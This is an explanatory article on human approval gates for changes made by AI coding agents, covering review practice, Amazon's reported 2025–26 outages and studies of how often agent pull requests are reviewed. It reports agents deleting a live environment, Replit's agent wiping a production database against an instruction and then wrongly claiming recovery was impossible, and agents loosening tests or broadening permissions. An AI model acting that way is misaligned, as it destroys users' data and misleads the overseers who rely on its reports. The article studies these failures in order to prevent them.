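# Human Deploy Gates for AI-Generated Changes: Reviewing Diffs, Evaluation Results and New Tools Before Release

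## How a change made by a coding agent reaches users

A human deploy gate is a step in software delivery where an authorised person must approve a particular version of a change before it enters production, the machines and services on which real users depend. The practice is older than AI agents, but coding agents have changed what people are asked to approve. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits software in many steps on its own, such as reading files, running commands and proposing changes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite surveys in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. Some of the software that coding agents edit is itself an AI agent, whose behaviour depends on its code, its prompt (the standing instructions to its language model) and the tools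 it can call, so a reviewer has more than code to check.

In this invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent, a language model that answers questions about orders and deliveries. When a customer asks for a refund, the support agent hands the conversation to a member of staff. The shop wants the support agent to handle simple refunds itself, so an engineer asks a coding agent to make the change. The coding agent rewrites part of the support agent's prompt, changes 40 lines of code and adds a tool called `issue_refund` that lets the support agent send money to customers.

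### From request to release

The coding agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the shop's code, so its edits don't affect customers while it works, provided it has no passwords for the live systems. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, which submits the proposed change for checks and review before it joins the shared code. The pull request shows the diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes.

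Automated checks come next. Ordinary tests confirm that the code builds and that existing functions still work. For a change to an AI agent, the team can also run an evaluation suite, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, to measure how the agent now behaves. Sometimes a person has to start the checks. The code-hosting service GitHub treats its own coding agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor to an open-source project, and by default automated workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until someone clicks a button. GitHub explains in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that these workflows may have access to secrets and repository permissions. Waiting for approval slows testing, and since March 2026 administrators have been able to turn the requirement off.

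Then someone reviews the pull request and approves it or sends it back. Three steps follow approval, and they are easy to confuse. The merge adds the change to the shared code, deployment puts the new version on production machines, and release makes the change take effect for users. A team can separate deployment from release with a feature flag, which is a switch inside the software. The simplest form that Microsoft describes in *Understand releases and deployments* is an "if" statement around the new code. *10 key terms and concepts*, an explainer on feature flags, compares deployed code behind an unused flag to commented-out code, because it is in production but no user runs it.

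The time between the three events varies considerably. In 2020, Clare Liguori, a developer at Amazon, described a system in which merging a change starts the pipeline, the automated sequence that tests the change and carries it to production. She called code review the last manual approval a change receives before deployment, in an article that AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud-computing company, attached to its comments to the US standards agency NIST. The team behind Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, spaces out the later stages. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes merged changes that go behind a flag, reach Anthropic's own employees first, and then spread gradually to everyone else.

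### Where a person can stop the change

A human gate can sit at any of these joints, and the position decides what a refusal is still worth.

| Position of the gate | What a refusal still prevents | What it comes too late for |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checks run | The agent's code running with the secrets that the checks can reach | Anything the coding agent did while it worked |
| Before the merge | The change entering the code on which colleagues build | Anything that happened during the checks |
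| Before deployment | The version running on production machines with production passwords | Other work that already builds on the merged code |
| Before release | The change taking effect for users | Faults that appear as soon as the code loads in production |

Refusing a change early wastes little work because nobody has built on it yet, but a later refusal can rest on better evidence. At the merge, the shop's reviewer sees one pull request. By deployment, that pull request may be in the same version as several others, and customers will get the combination. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes how a team can require approval at this point. The team can list up to six users or groups as reviewers, one of whom must approve, and the deployment job cannot read the environment's secrets until someone does. With a gate at release, the shop could also decide on a single tool separately.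 It could deploy the new version with `issue_refund` switched off, watch it for a while (a soft deploy), and require another approval before turning the tool on.

### The parts of a working gate

Wherever a deploy gate sits, approval is a formality unless there is an identified version to review, evidence about that version, a person with the authority to refuse it, and a mechanism that blocks anything unapproved.

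A version is a fixed combination of code, prompt, model, tools and settings that engineers can run again exactly. For agents, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) add permissions and approval policies to this list in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers. The model is often hard to keep fixed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that companies that rent a language model over the internet get very little detail about its version, and that the same prompt can produce different answers from one run to the next. A team can therefore freeze its prompt and code and still not know for certain that it is running last week's model. The approval also has to stay attached to the version. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the service records the state of the diff at approval and, if the team has turned the option on, can dismiss the approval when the diff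 later changes.

The evidence a reviewer had when making a decision tends to be lost afterwards. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log entry, "Alice approved", that omits what she approved and which policy applied at the time. The paper's design stores her decision with a fixed copy of the material she reviewed, and a separate program compares that record with the pending action before it goes ahead. The researchers tested the design by replaying 271,035 traces from public records of code review, translation and writing assistance. This showed that the design is feasible, but it is still unknown whether it prevents bad releases in a working company.

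The person who approves a change must be able to reject it, and must be someone other than whoever wants it. GitHub applies this rule to its coding agent. Where a repository requires approvals, a user who asks Copilot for a pull request can't count their own approval toward the required number (GitHub, *Review output from Copilot*). But since September 2026, administrators have been able to let an AI reviewer's approval count, so "approved" no longer guarantees that a person approved the change (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default. Some gates leave people out by design. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes one that scores a new version on five dimensions, then promotes it, holds it or rolls production back. Such a gate can catch severe regressions early, as it did in the paper's case study, but its scores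 don't cover whether the shop wants software to pay out money at all.

Enforcement is the part of a deploy gate that teams most easily assume they have. Ge and colleagues distinguish between a record that informs a decision and a release process that imposes one. They discuss a tool that lists every change in an agent's permissions for a reviewer but leaves blocking the release to other software. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a weakness peculiar to agents. In the past, the person who approved a merge on GitHub usually also held the login used to carry it out. Now an agent may hold that login while a human reads the diff elsewhere, so the merge can go ahead without the human's approval. They propose giving the login only to the program that checks the approval.

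Google has run a check of this sort at deployment. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, dated May 2024, describes the check in Borg, the system that runs jobs across Google's machines. Borg issues a job the credentials it needs only after confirming that the job meets the service's policy. By default, the policy requires submitted code and configuration, which are generally reviewed before submission. The check applies even if the employee requesting the deployment has every other permission. An engineer can override it in an emergency but must give a justification, and the system logs a copy of the code and notifies a central security team. GitHub is less strict, since administrators are exempt from its merge rules and can bypass its deployment rules unless someone changes the settings.

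### Approving actions while the agent works

Developers also approve things much earlier, when a coding agent stops mid-task and asks to run a command or open a file. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as one of several common checkpoints, alongside reviewing results afterwards and letting the agent run until some sign of risk appears. These approvals are separate from the deploy gate because they cover a single immediate action, usually on the developer's own machine. At the deploy gate, a reviewer approves a finished version that will keep running for users after everyone has stopped watching it.

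Reviewing the diff and reviewing the agent's actions cannot replace each other. A command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the diff, and a hundred harmless commands can produce a harmful change. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that, of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The sample was not representative, but the comparison is within the same people, so the difference is hard to attribute to some developers being careless in general.

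People also become less attentive as approval requests accumulate. Anthropic, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. It also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, and the experiment didn't measure how well people review diffs. Anthropic also published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the gap between prompts and plans is some reason to ask reviewers for a few substantial decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

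### What the reviewer of the refund change receives

The shop puts its gate before deployment. The reviewer gets the diff, the new tool's definition and an evaluation delta, which is the difference in results between the current and proposed versions on the same cases. The current version passes 430 of the 500 cases in the shop's suite and the proposed version passes 440, a gain of two percentage points.

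Only the diff shows the reviewer exactly what the coding agent changed. Here the agent deleted the instruction to pass refund requests to staff, as the task required. It also deleted the instruction to confirm a customer's identity before discussing an order, which nobody asked it to do. The 500 test cases will not catch this second deletion if every customer in them is who they claim to be. But reading a prompt is a poor way to learn how a model will respond to it. The new refund instructions might make the support agent worse at delivery questions for no reason visible in the text, and the reviewer could discover this only by running the two versions side by side.

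A positive delta over all 500 cases can hide a loss on a slice, a subset of cases that share a feature, such as questions about refunds. For this reason, *Test Before You Deploy* recommends judging an update by separate categories of risk rather than by one global score. If the shop wrote its cases before the tool existed, the delta also won't show whether the support agent refunds the right amount, because none of the cases tests that.

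A tool definition gives a model the name, description and input format of an action it can call. The one for `issue_refund` takes an order number, an amount and a reason. These lines look like any others in the diff, but they deserve a separate review because they add a capability, meaning an effect that the deployed system can have on the world. Before this change, no mistake in the prompt could have made the support agent pay anyone. The reviewer may also notice that the definition sets no upper limit on the amount, and go back to the 40 lines of code to check for one.

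### AWS's written version of the practice

AWS gives guidance on approving such changes in its Agentic AI Lens, a collection of recommendations for companies that run agents on its cloud. The central page, *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* (an SME is a subject-matter expert), sorts changes into tiers by risk. Minor changes to prompt wording need only automated validation. New tool integrations and structural changes to the prompt also need peer review. New categories of tool, more autonomy for the agent, a different model or altered guardrails need approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. AWS reasons that a heavy process for every change slows routine work and tempts people to bypass it.

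How the refund change is classified determines who must approve it. An engineer in a hurry could classify `issue_refund` as one more integration, which a single colleague could approve. But if the support agent has so far only looked things up, a tool that pays out money is surely a new category, and the shop's business owner should have a say. AWS leaves each team to define the criteria. Prompt edits are also hard to classify. AWS puts minor wording changes in the lowest tier, but in *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* it lists treating prompt changes as low-risk because they involve no code as a common mistake. The two positions are consistent only if the team runs its evaluation on every edit, however small, and uses the result to decide whether the change was minor.

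AWS wants teams to set pass marks for those evaluations in advance. *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* (CI/CD means automated building, testing and delivery) lists task completion, hallucination rate and tool selection accuracy as measures. AWS suggests starting with thresholds that match the current version and tightening them over time. Automated validation runs before human review, so reviewers spend no time on changes that fail it. AWS weakens the human review by allowing low-risk changes to be approved automatically when an approver doesn't respond, while other changes go to a backup approver. A change wrongly classed as low-risk could therefore go live without anyone approving it.

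AWS sells the services these recommendations mention and gives no figures on how well the recommendations work. A similar arrangement has some evidence from practice. Ge and colleagues describe a framework at the digital bank Nubank that combines versioned prompts, an evaluation gate, gradual rollout and transfer to human staff, and they report five deployments in customer support. Those reports cover the whole workflow, and nobody has measured the separate effect of the rules for handing over to a human.

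If a version passes and still goes wrong, AWS relies on rollback, which returns production to an earlier version. It advises teams to roll back to a version they have explicitly marked as known-good, since the previous one may be only an hour old. It also advises them to finish in under five minutes and to rehearse every quarter. According to AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, teams that never rehearse can discover problems such as missing permissions and prompts that no longer match their tools. A rollback at the shop would take `issue_refund` away from the support agent within minutes, but it would not reverse the refunds the agent had already paid. Before approving the tool, the reviewer should ask how those refunds would be remedied.

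## Amazon, 2025–26: outages and a reported sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes

The online shop's gate works only while the coding agent has no passwords for the live systems. According to the Financial Times, a coding agent at Amazon had that kind of access in December 2025 and took down a cloud service. In March 2026 Amazon's retail site had several outages in one week, and the newspaper reported that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues. Amazon says no such rule exists and disputes how much AI had to do with the outages.

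### The AWS interruption of December 2025

According to a Hong Kong newspaper, The Standard, which summarised the Financial Times's report, engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service was interrupted for 13 hours. The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The interruption became public around 20 February 2026.

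In a public correction, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the event as brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* places the event in one of AWS's two regions in China. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Corey Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs, objects that "one of 39 regions" understates the outage. He says Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's separate mainland China division.

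The two sides also disagree about how many events there were. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times about two recent outages related to AI agents and called both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

The two accounts of the December event are closer than the headlines suggest. Amazon's correction did not deny that Kiro made the change, and it gave no alternative to the reported 13 hours. The newspaper's sources blamed the agent for choosing a drastic action, while Amazon blamed the role that permitted it, and both contributed to the outage. Amazon's explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because a company can correct a role in an afternoon but cannot fix a model's judgement that quickly. But Amazon's reference to "any developer tool" goes too far, because few engineers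 asked to fix a fault would begin by deleting the environment. Permissions that nobody has ever misused can therefore become dangerous once an agent has them.

### The retail outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents on the retail site in a single week. Details of two have come out, largely from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. According to the documents, the incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant, Q, helped trigger it.

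A much larger outage on 5 March began at around 2 p.m. Eastern time and was mostly over by 8:16 p.m., according to Insurance Journal (2026). Shoppers could not check out or see prices. User reports on the tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 22,000. According to the internal documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, about fifty times the loss of 2 March. Amazon publicly attributed the outage to "a software code deployment". Someone had deployed the change without going through the formal documentation and approval process, according to the documents.

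Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who oversees Amazon's e-commerce infrastructure, put the outages on the agenda of a weekly meeting on 10 March. A document prepared for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions.

The next day Amazon published a second correction, saying that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, Amazon said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have. It also noted that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first claims. Amazon gave no date for the wiki incident, but it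 is probably the one on 2 March, since that is the incident for which the documents name Q.

Amazon's denial concerns AI-written code, while the deleted phrase referred to AI-assisted changes. An engineer who follows a chatbot's bad advice makes an AI-assisted change even if AI wrote none of the code, so the denial and the deleted phrase can both be accurate for that incident. The larger claim, that AI had contributed to a pattern of failures since the previous summer, rests on a draft that Amazon withdrew. The author may have removed the claim because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

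### Three review rules

Press coverage tended to merge three separate rules into one.

| Rule | What it covers | Where it comes from | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory peer review | Access to production at AWS | Amazon's February statement | Confirmed |
| Sign-off by a more senior engineer | AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers in retail technology | The Financial Times, citing an email from Treadwell | Denied |
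| Two reviewers for each change, for 90 days | About 335 retail systems that directly affect customers | Business Insider, citing internal documents | Not addressed in the statement of 11 March |

Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, describes the reported sign-off rule and Amazon's reply that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such approval. *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* paraphrases a slightly narrower reply that Amazon gave to Canadian Occupational Safety, which was that senior sign-off was not required on *every* AI-assisted change.

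The third rule may explain part of the confusion. Treadwell wrote that temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. Engineers working on those systems also had to use an internal documentation and approval tool, and an automated system that applied Amazon's reliability rules. These requirements depend on which system an engineer is changing, not on whether AI was involved, so Amazon could impose them and still truthfully deny any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. There is good evidence that Amazon tightened review of its critical retail systems, but the evidence for a rule aimed at AI-assisted work is one newspaper's account of an email, and Amazon flatly denied such a rule.

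### Whether a second reader would have caught the faults

Suppose the sign-off rule had existed before December. Its value would have depended on how each change reached production.

An experienced engineer shown a plan to delete and recreate a live environment would very likely have objected. The fault is fairly easy to spot because the danger is in the action itself, not in a subtle detail of the code. But the employee quoted by the Financial Times said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". If so, there was no pull request for a colleague to read, and a rule about reviewing pull requests would not have applied.

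Senior review suits the wiki incident better. The change probably looked reasonable because it followed documentation that had once been current. A reviewer could have caught it only by knowing that the wiki was out of date, which a long-serving engineer is more likely to know than a new one. The rule would also have applied only if someone had classed the change as AI-assisted. A person made the change, and the diff would not have shown where the idea came from.

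If the internal documents are right, Amazon already had an approval process on 5 March and someone deployed a change without going through it. Requiring a second approval would not stop a change that is deployed without any. Amazon needed a mechanism that blocks unapproved changes, so the approval tool in the 90-day reset would help only if it can block deployments as well as record them. Canadian Occupational Safety notes that some media coverage blamed AI coding tools for this outage too, but the internal documents, as NDTV summarises them, mention an AI tool only for 2 March. Whether or not AI played a part, a sign-off rule would probably not have prevented the 5 March outage, which was by far the most expensive failure of the week on the available figures.

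### Why the agent must not hold production credentials

The weakness that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe for merges applies to any command in production. If the credential behind a command (a password, key or role) grants the necessary permission, the system runs the command whether or not a colleague has read the plan. An agent that already has permission to delete an environment can therefore do so before, during or after the review, so requiring approval works only if the agent waits for it.

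A gate prevents unapproved changes only if the agent can't change production with its own credentials, pick up stronger ones (for example, from a password stored in a file or an engineer's logged-in session), or edit the gate's settings. The deployment pipeline can then hold the only credential that changes production and use it only on approved versions. At the shop, the refund change could still be in review when the coding agent, running on a laptop where the engineer is logged in to production, deploys the new version to try to fix a failing test. Customers would begin to receive refunds before the reviewer rejected the change.

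Amazon's confirmed remedy, peer review for production access, at least puts a check in the right place, but its effect depends on what the peer approves. If a colleague approves an hour of access for an engineer, and the engineer hands the session to an agent, nobody has reviewed what the agent will do. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for an agent. Any rule on agent access is hard to enforce when agents act through people's accounts, because the system can identify only the engineer's role.

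Withholding credentials from an agent that repairs faults makes it wait for approval during an outage, when it is most useful and delay prolongs the damage. Teams can reduce this delay by splitting the permissions, so that the agent can read logs and restart a machine by itself but needs a separate, short-lived credential to delete anything. This ensures that someone reviews each deletion, but the reviewer can still approve a bad one.

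Replit, a company whose agent builds and hosts apps from plain-English instructions, had met the same problem in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the agent and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The agent ran a command that wiped the app's production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, and then wrongly told him that a rollback could not recover the data. Lemkin's instruction was a kind of human gate, but it existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent had enough access to act against it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones. With the databases separated, the same mistaken command during development would destroy test data instead. This protection works even if the agent disobeys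 and nobody is watching, although a change to the real database still has to pass through a gate at some point.

### What sign-off costs in senior engineers' time

Neither Amazon nor the newspapers published an estimate of how much review time the reported rule would require. As a rough example, if one senior engineer reviews for six colleagues, each of whom finishes three AI-assisted changes a day, and a careful review takes 20 minutes, the engineer spends six hours a day reviewing. If better agents double the colleagues' output, the engineer must either fall behind or cut each review to 10 minutes.

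Real teams may already be well past those numbers. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, says a single engineer on her team might run as many as 50 agents at once (Doerrfeld, 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). If each agent opened one pull request a day, reviewing that engineer's pull requests at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours a day.

Quinn argues that mandatory review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Two things weaken his argument: Roytburg describes the October cuts as mostly middle managers, and it is unclear how many of the others could have reviewed code. Still, when a company adds review while cutting staff, the remaining employees have to take time from other work to do it.

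*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies. They estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, and that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. Some 81% reported a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. These figures are managers' estimates, and Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells debugging software. Even so, they suggest that teams later spend some of the time they save on review debugging faults that already affect customers.

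The two-reviewer rule for 335 systems uses this time better than the reported sign-off rule would. A rule triggered by AI assistance covers more of a team's work every month as the tools spread, including trivial changes to unimportant systems, while the number of systems that can stop customers from ordering grows much more slowly. A rule triggered by AI assistance also gives engineers a reason not to say they used AI.

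### Amazon's guidance by November 2026

Amazon still encouraged its engineers to use AI after the outages. In July 2026 its chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that AI coding tools make the ability to review and check code more important. On 27 October the company published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo about a revised role guideline, which sets out what it expects of engineers. The memo tells them to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible and to judge themselves by long-term results for customers.

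The memo also acknowledges that some teams had been measuring AI use directly, through token usage (the volume of text a model processes) or the number of code changes. It calls these measures deeply flawed and warns that they could do harm if they became targets, but says they have so far correlated well with the results Amazon wants. An engineer judged on the number of changes shipped has a reason to resent every refusal at a deploy gate. Amazon's leaders chose not to define good practice with AI because they expected any definition to look outdated within a year. The guideline therefore sets a goal but doesn't specify how much review a given change needs.

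In December, Kam described her own team's approach to that question using an old Amazon distinction between "two-way doors", which are decisions that are easy to undo, and "one-way doors", which are very hard to reverse. Optional extensions to Kiro can ship quickly, while the design of its memory gets more scrutiny because users come to depend on it. By the same test, the shop's `issue_refund` is a one-way door even if its diff is small.

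## Public code repositories: how often agents' changes are reviewed and what a diff can show

Public code repositories let anyone see who commented on a pull request and how soon it merged. That is a better record than outsiders have of Amazon's outages, which they know about mainly from leaked documents and company denials. In 2026, several research groups used repository records to count how often people visibly reviewed agents' changes. Their figures range from one in six changes to nearly nine in ten, depending largely on the months covered and on what the researchers counted as review.

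### How often a person reviews an agent's change

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had only AI reviewers, and the remaining 16% showed some sign of human involvement. Many of these repositories review little of anything, so the low rate doesn't necessarily reflect neglect of agents' work in particular. In repositories that also had pull requests from human developers, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'.

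The reviews themselves differed more. People worked without an AI reviewer in 25% of reviewed pull requests from humans, but only 8% of those from agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on humans' changes. Such a comment counts as human participation even if its author never judged the change. The records can also miss real reviews, since someone may read a diff closely and merge it without commenting.

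An unreviewed change matters more when it touches the files that control testing and deployment. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) started with 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, about 1,200 of which changed both application code and deployment files. They matched the agents' pull requests that changed both with similar ones that changed only application code. Of the agents' pull requests that changed both, 43.1% of 687 in one dataset and 56.2% of 80 in another merged with no comment or review from anyone but the author, in a median of under 31 minutes. Among comparable changes by human developers, 19% of 79 merged without outside comment or review.

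Agents' pull requests were not consistently reviewed more often when they included deployment files. In the larger dataset, unreviewed merges were slightly less common for pull requests with these files (43.1% against 47.2%). In the smaller one, they were more common (56.2% against 42.5%), though with 80 pairs that difference could be due to chance.

The study covered 2,232 pull requests of all types from outside contributors, who had no permission to change the repository themselves. People reviewed 63.6% of the agents' pull requests in this group and 82.7% of the humans', a difference of 19 percentage points. After adjusting for size and other differences, the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents' pull requests. Odds are the number of reviewed pull requests for each unreviewed one, so this figure does not mean that the review rate was 63.7% lower.

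Review of agents' changes also seems to have been unusually lax in summer 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers the histories of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. Early in that record, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human developers. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

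Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' changes that went unreviewed varied widely by type: 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), and 25% for bug fixes. The rates for human developers ranged only from 8% to 14%. The researchers suggest that projects save their attention for the changes that look riskiest. That is sensible for refactoring but riskier for tests, because a bad test, though it cannot break production by itself, can let through every later mistake it should have caught.

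Review has increased, but independent review has not increased much. On average, the person who ran the agent was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of a project's agent-written pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human developers commenting alone on their own work. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this can count as progress or decline, depending on whether the agent is seen as an author or a tool. Either way, a deploy gate still needs a second person's approval.

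### What the merge and rejection figures leave out

Even a visible review may have had no effect on the change. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 agent-written pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. Of the 364 merged pull requests, 79% had no visible revision prompted by a reviewer. Another 15% needed a reviewer's feedback or the reviewer's own edits, mostly to add tests, fix the configuration of automated checks or follow the project's conventions.

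The 353 rejections were just as hard to interpret. The agent had clearly failed in only 36% of them. Another 31% were duplicates, abandoned attempts or changes rejected for other workflow reasons, and the remaining 33% had no stated reason. A team that treats its rejection rate as the agent's error rate could be badly wrong.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by type of reviewer. It found that 45.2% of the 281 pull requests reviewed only by AI tools were merged, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. It also found that many of the AI tools' comments on abandoned changes raised nothing important. Those comments may not have caused the lower merge rate, because people may have ignored changes that nobody wanted. The tools date from 2025, and AI reviewers have improved since then.

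### Why companies may see different figures

Four of these five studies use AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, so they do not independently confirm one another. The averages also depend on the mix of agents. OpenAI's Codex wrote 77% of the pull requests in Soualhi and Suleiman's larger dataset and accounted for 90% of the unreviewed merges there. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five agents, found that GitHub's Copilot received an average of 3.6 human reviews per pull request, while Codex and Devin, another coding agent, typically received one or two. A company that uses one agent, set up in one way, could see results far from the average.

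Companies also work differently from open-source projects. They can require an approval before every merge, which would bring the unreviewed share close to zero without making anyone read more carefully. Colleagues can also discuss a change in a meeting or a private chat, which leaves no record in the repository. Soualhi and Suleiman add that their findings may not hold at companies with dedicated reliability engineers, their own build systems and gradual rollouts.

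Companies may not review any better. The Undo survey of engineering leaders suggests that they often ship AI-generated code before they understand it. An unreviewed change can also do harm sooner at a company. If merging starts the deployment pipeline, the change could reach customers within the hour, whereas in many open-source projects it waits for the next published version and users decide when to install it.

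A company can get a better figure from its own records by counting how often someone other than the requester asked for a substantive change to an agent's pull request, and how often a fault later turned up in one that nobody had questioned. Few requests for changes and many later faults would suggest that people are approving diffs without reading them.

### What persuades a reviewer

Repository records contain little about why a reviewer approved a change, so Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Each answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less.

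| What reviewers reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases is what most often satisfies them | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often satisfies them | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They block approval when one part remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They approve and write down the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The reviewers were more likely to run or inspect the tests on an AI-written change, but less willing to accept a pass as sufficient. They also gave lower priority to the pull request's description and higher priority to running the code themselves. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as unwritten business rules. About 30% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and a similar share could not tell what the author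 had intended.

Agarwal and colleagues analysed a sample of 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads with the help of language models and found the same two complaints, about plausible code and missing intent. Practitioners wrote that tidy, conventional-looking code made them less watchful, and that they had no author to ask why a piece of code was there. These are opinions, and the researchers warn that AI may have written some of the posts.

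A second paper on the survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), describes what reviewers wanted before they were willing to start a review: a change of limited scope, a reason specific to the project, evidence beyond passing automated checks, someone to answer questions, and a named person to maintain the code after it merges. A coding agent can supply the first and sometimes the second, but the engineer who ran it has to supply the rest.

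Developers may be less strict in practice than they say they are in surveys. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. If that holds for whole pull requests, splitting a large change into small ones would protect a team better than labelling it "AI-generated".

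### Reading the support agent's 40 lines

In the refund example, the 40 changed lines of code are spread over five files.

| File | Lines | What the coding agent changed |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent's permissions | 4 | Gives it full access to the payment service |
| Automated checks | 2 | Gives the tests a password for the payment service |
| Dependencies | 2 | Adds the payment company's software library |
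| Tests | 8 | Adds a test of a successful refund and edits an older test |
| Refund function | 24 | Looks up the order and sends the payment |

Before opening any of them, the reviewer should reread the engineer's request and list the changes it should require. Here those are a way to send refunds, permission to do so, new instructions in the prompt, and tests. Every part of the diff should match something on the list, and nothing on the list should be missing from the diff. The deletion of the instruction about confirming a customer's identity doesn't match anything on the list, so it needs an explanation. If the coding agent wrote the pull request's description, the reviewer shouldn't rely on it in place of the request, because a misunderstanding in the code will probably be in the description too.

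#### Permissions, dependencies and checks

The reviewer should read the eight lines in the first three files before the refund function, even though the function is longer and more interesting. A few lines of configuration can affect everything the software does, and people read the end of a diff with less care than the beginning. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to the files that set up servers, databases and access rights. When agents extended an existing setup, 24.1% of the changes broadened permissions. Roughly a quarter of the agents' migrations and removals could have destroyed resources that hold data.

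The support agent needs a new permission, but full access to the payment service would let it charge customers' cards as well as refund them. The reviewer should ask for the permission to be limited to issuing refunds. The reviewer should also check the new library, because it will run with the same access as the shop's own code.

The two lines in the automated checks need particular care. Soualhi and Suleiman explain that if a pull request changes the process that verifies it, a pass is no longer independent evidence. At the shop, the reviewer has to confirm that the tests still run in full and that the password opens the payment company's test system, where no real money moves. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring approval from someone other than the author whenever a change touches this kind of file. GitHub can enforce such a rule by file path, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing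 the file in a long diff.

#### Tests

When a coding agent's change breaks a test, the agent can make the test pass by fixing the code or by loosening the test. Deleted tests are easy to spot, but it is harder to notice that a test now accepts a wider range of answers, or that it replaces the code it was supposed to check with a stand-in that always succeeds.

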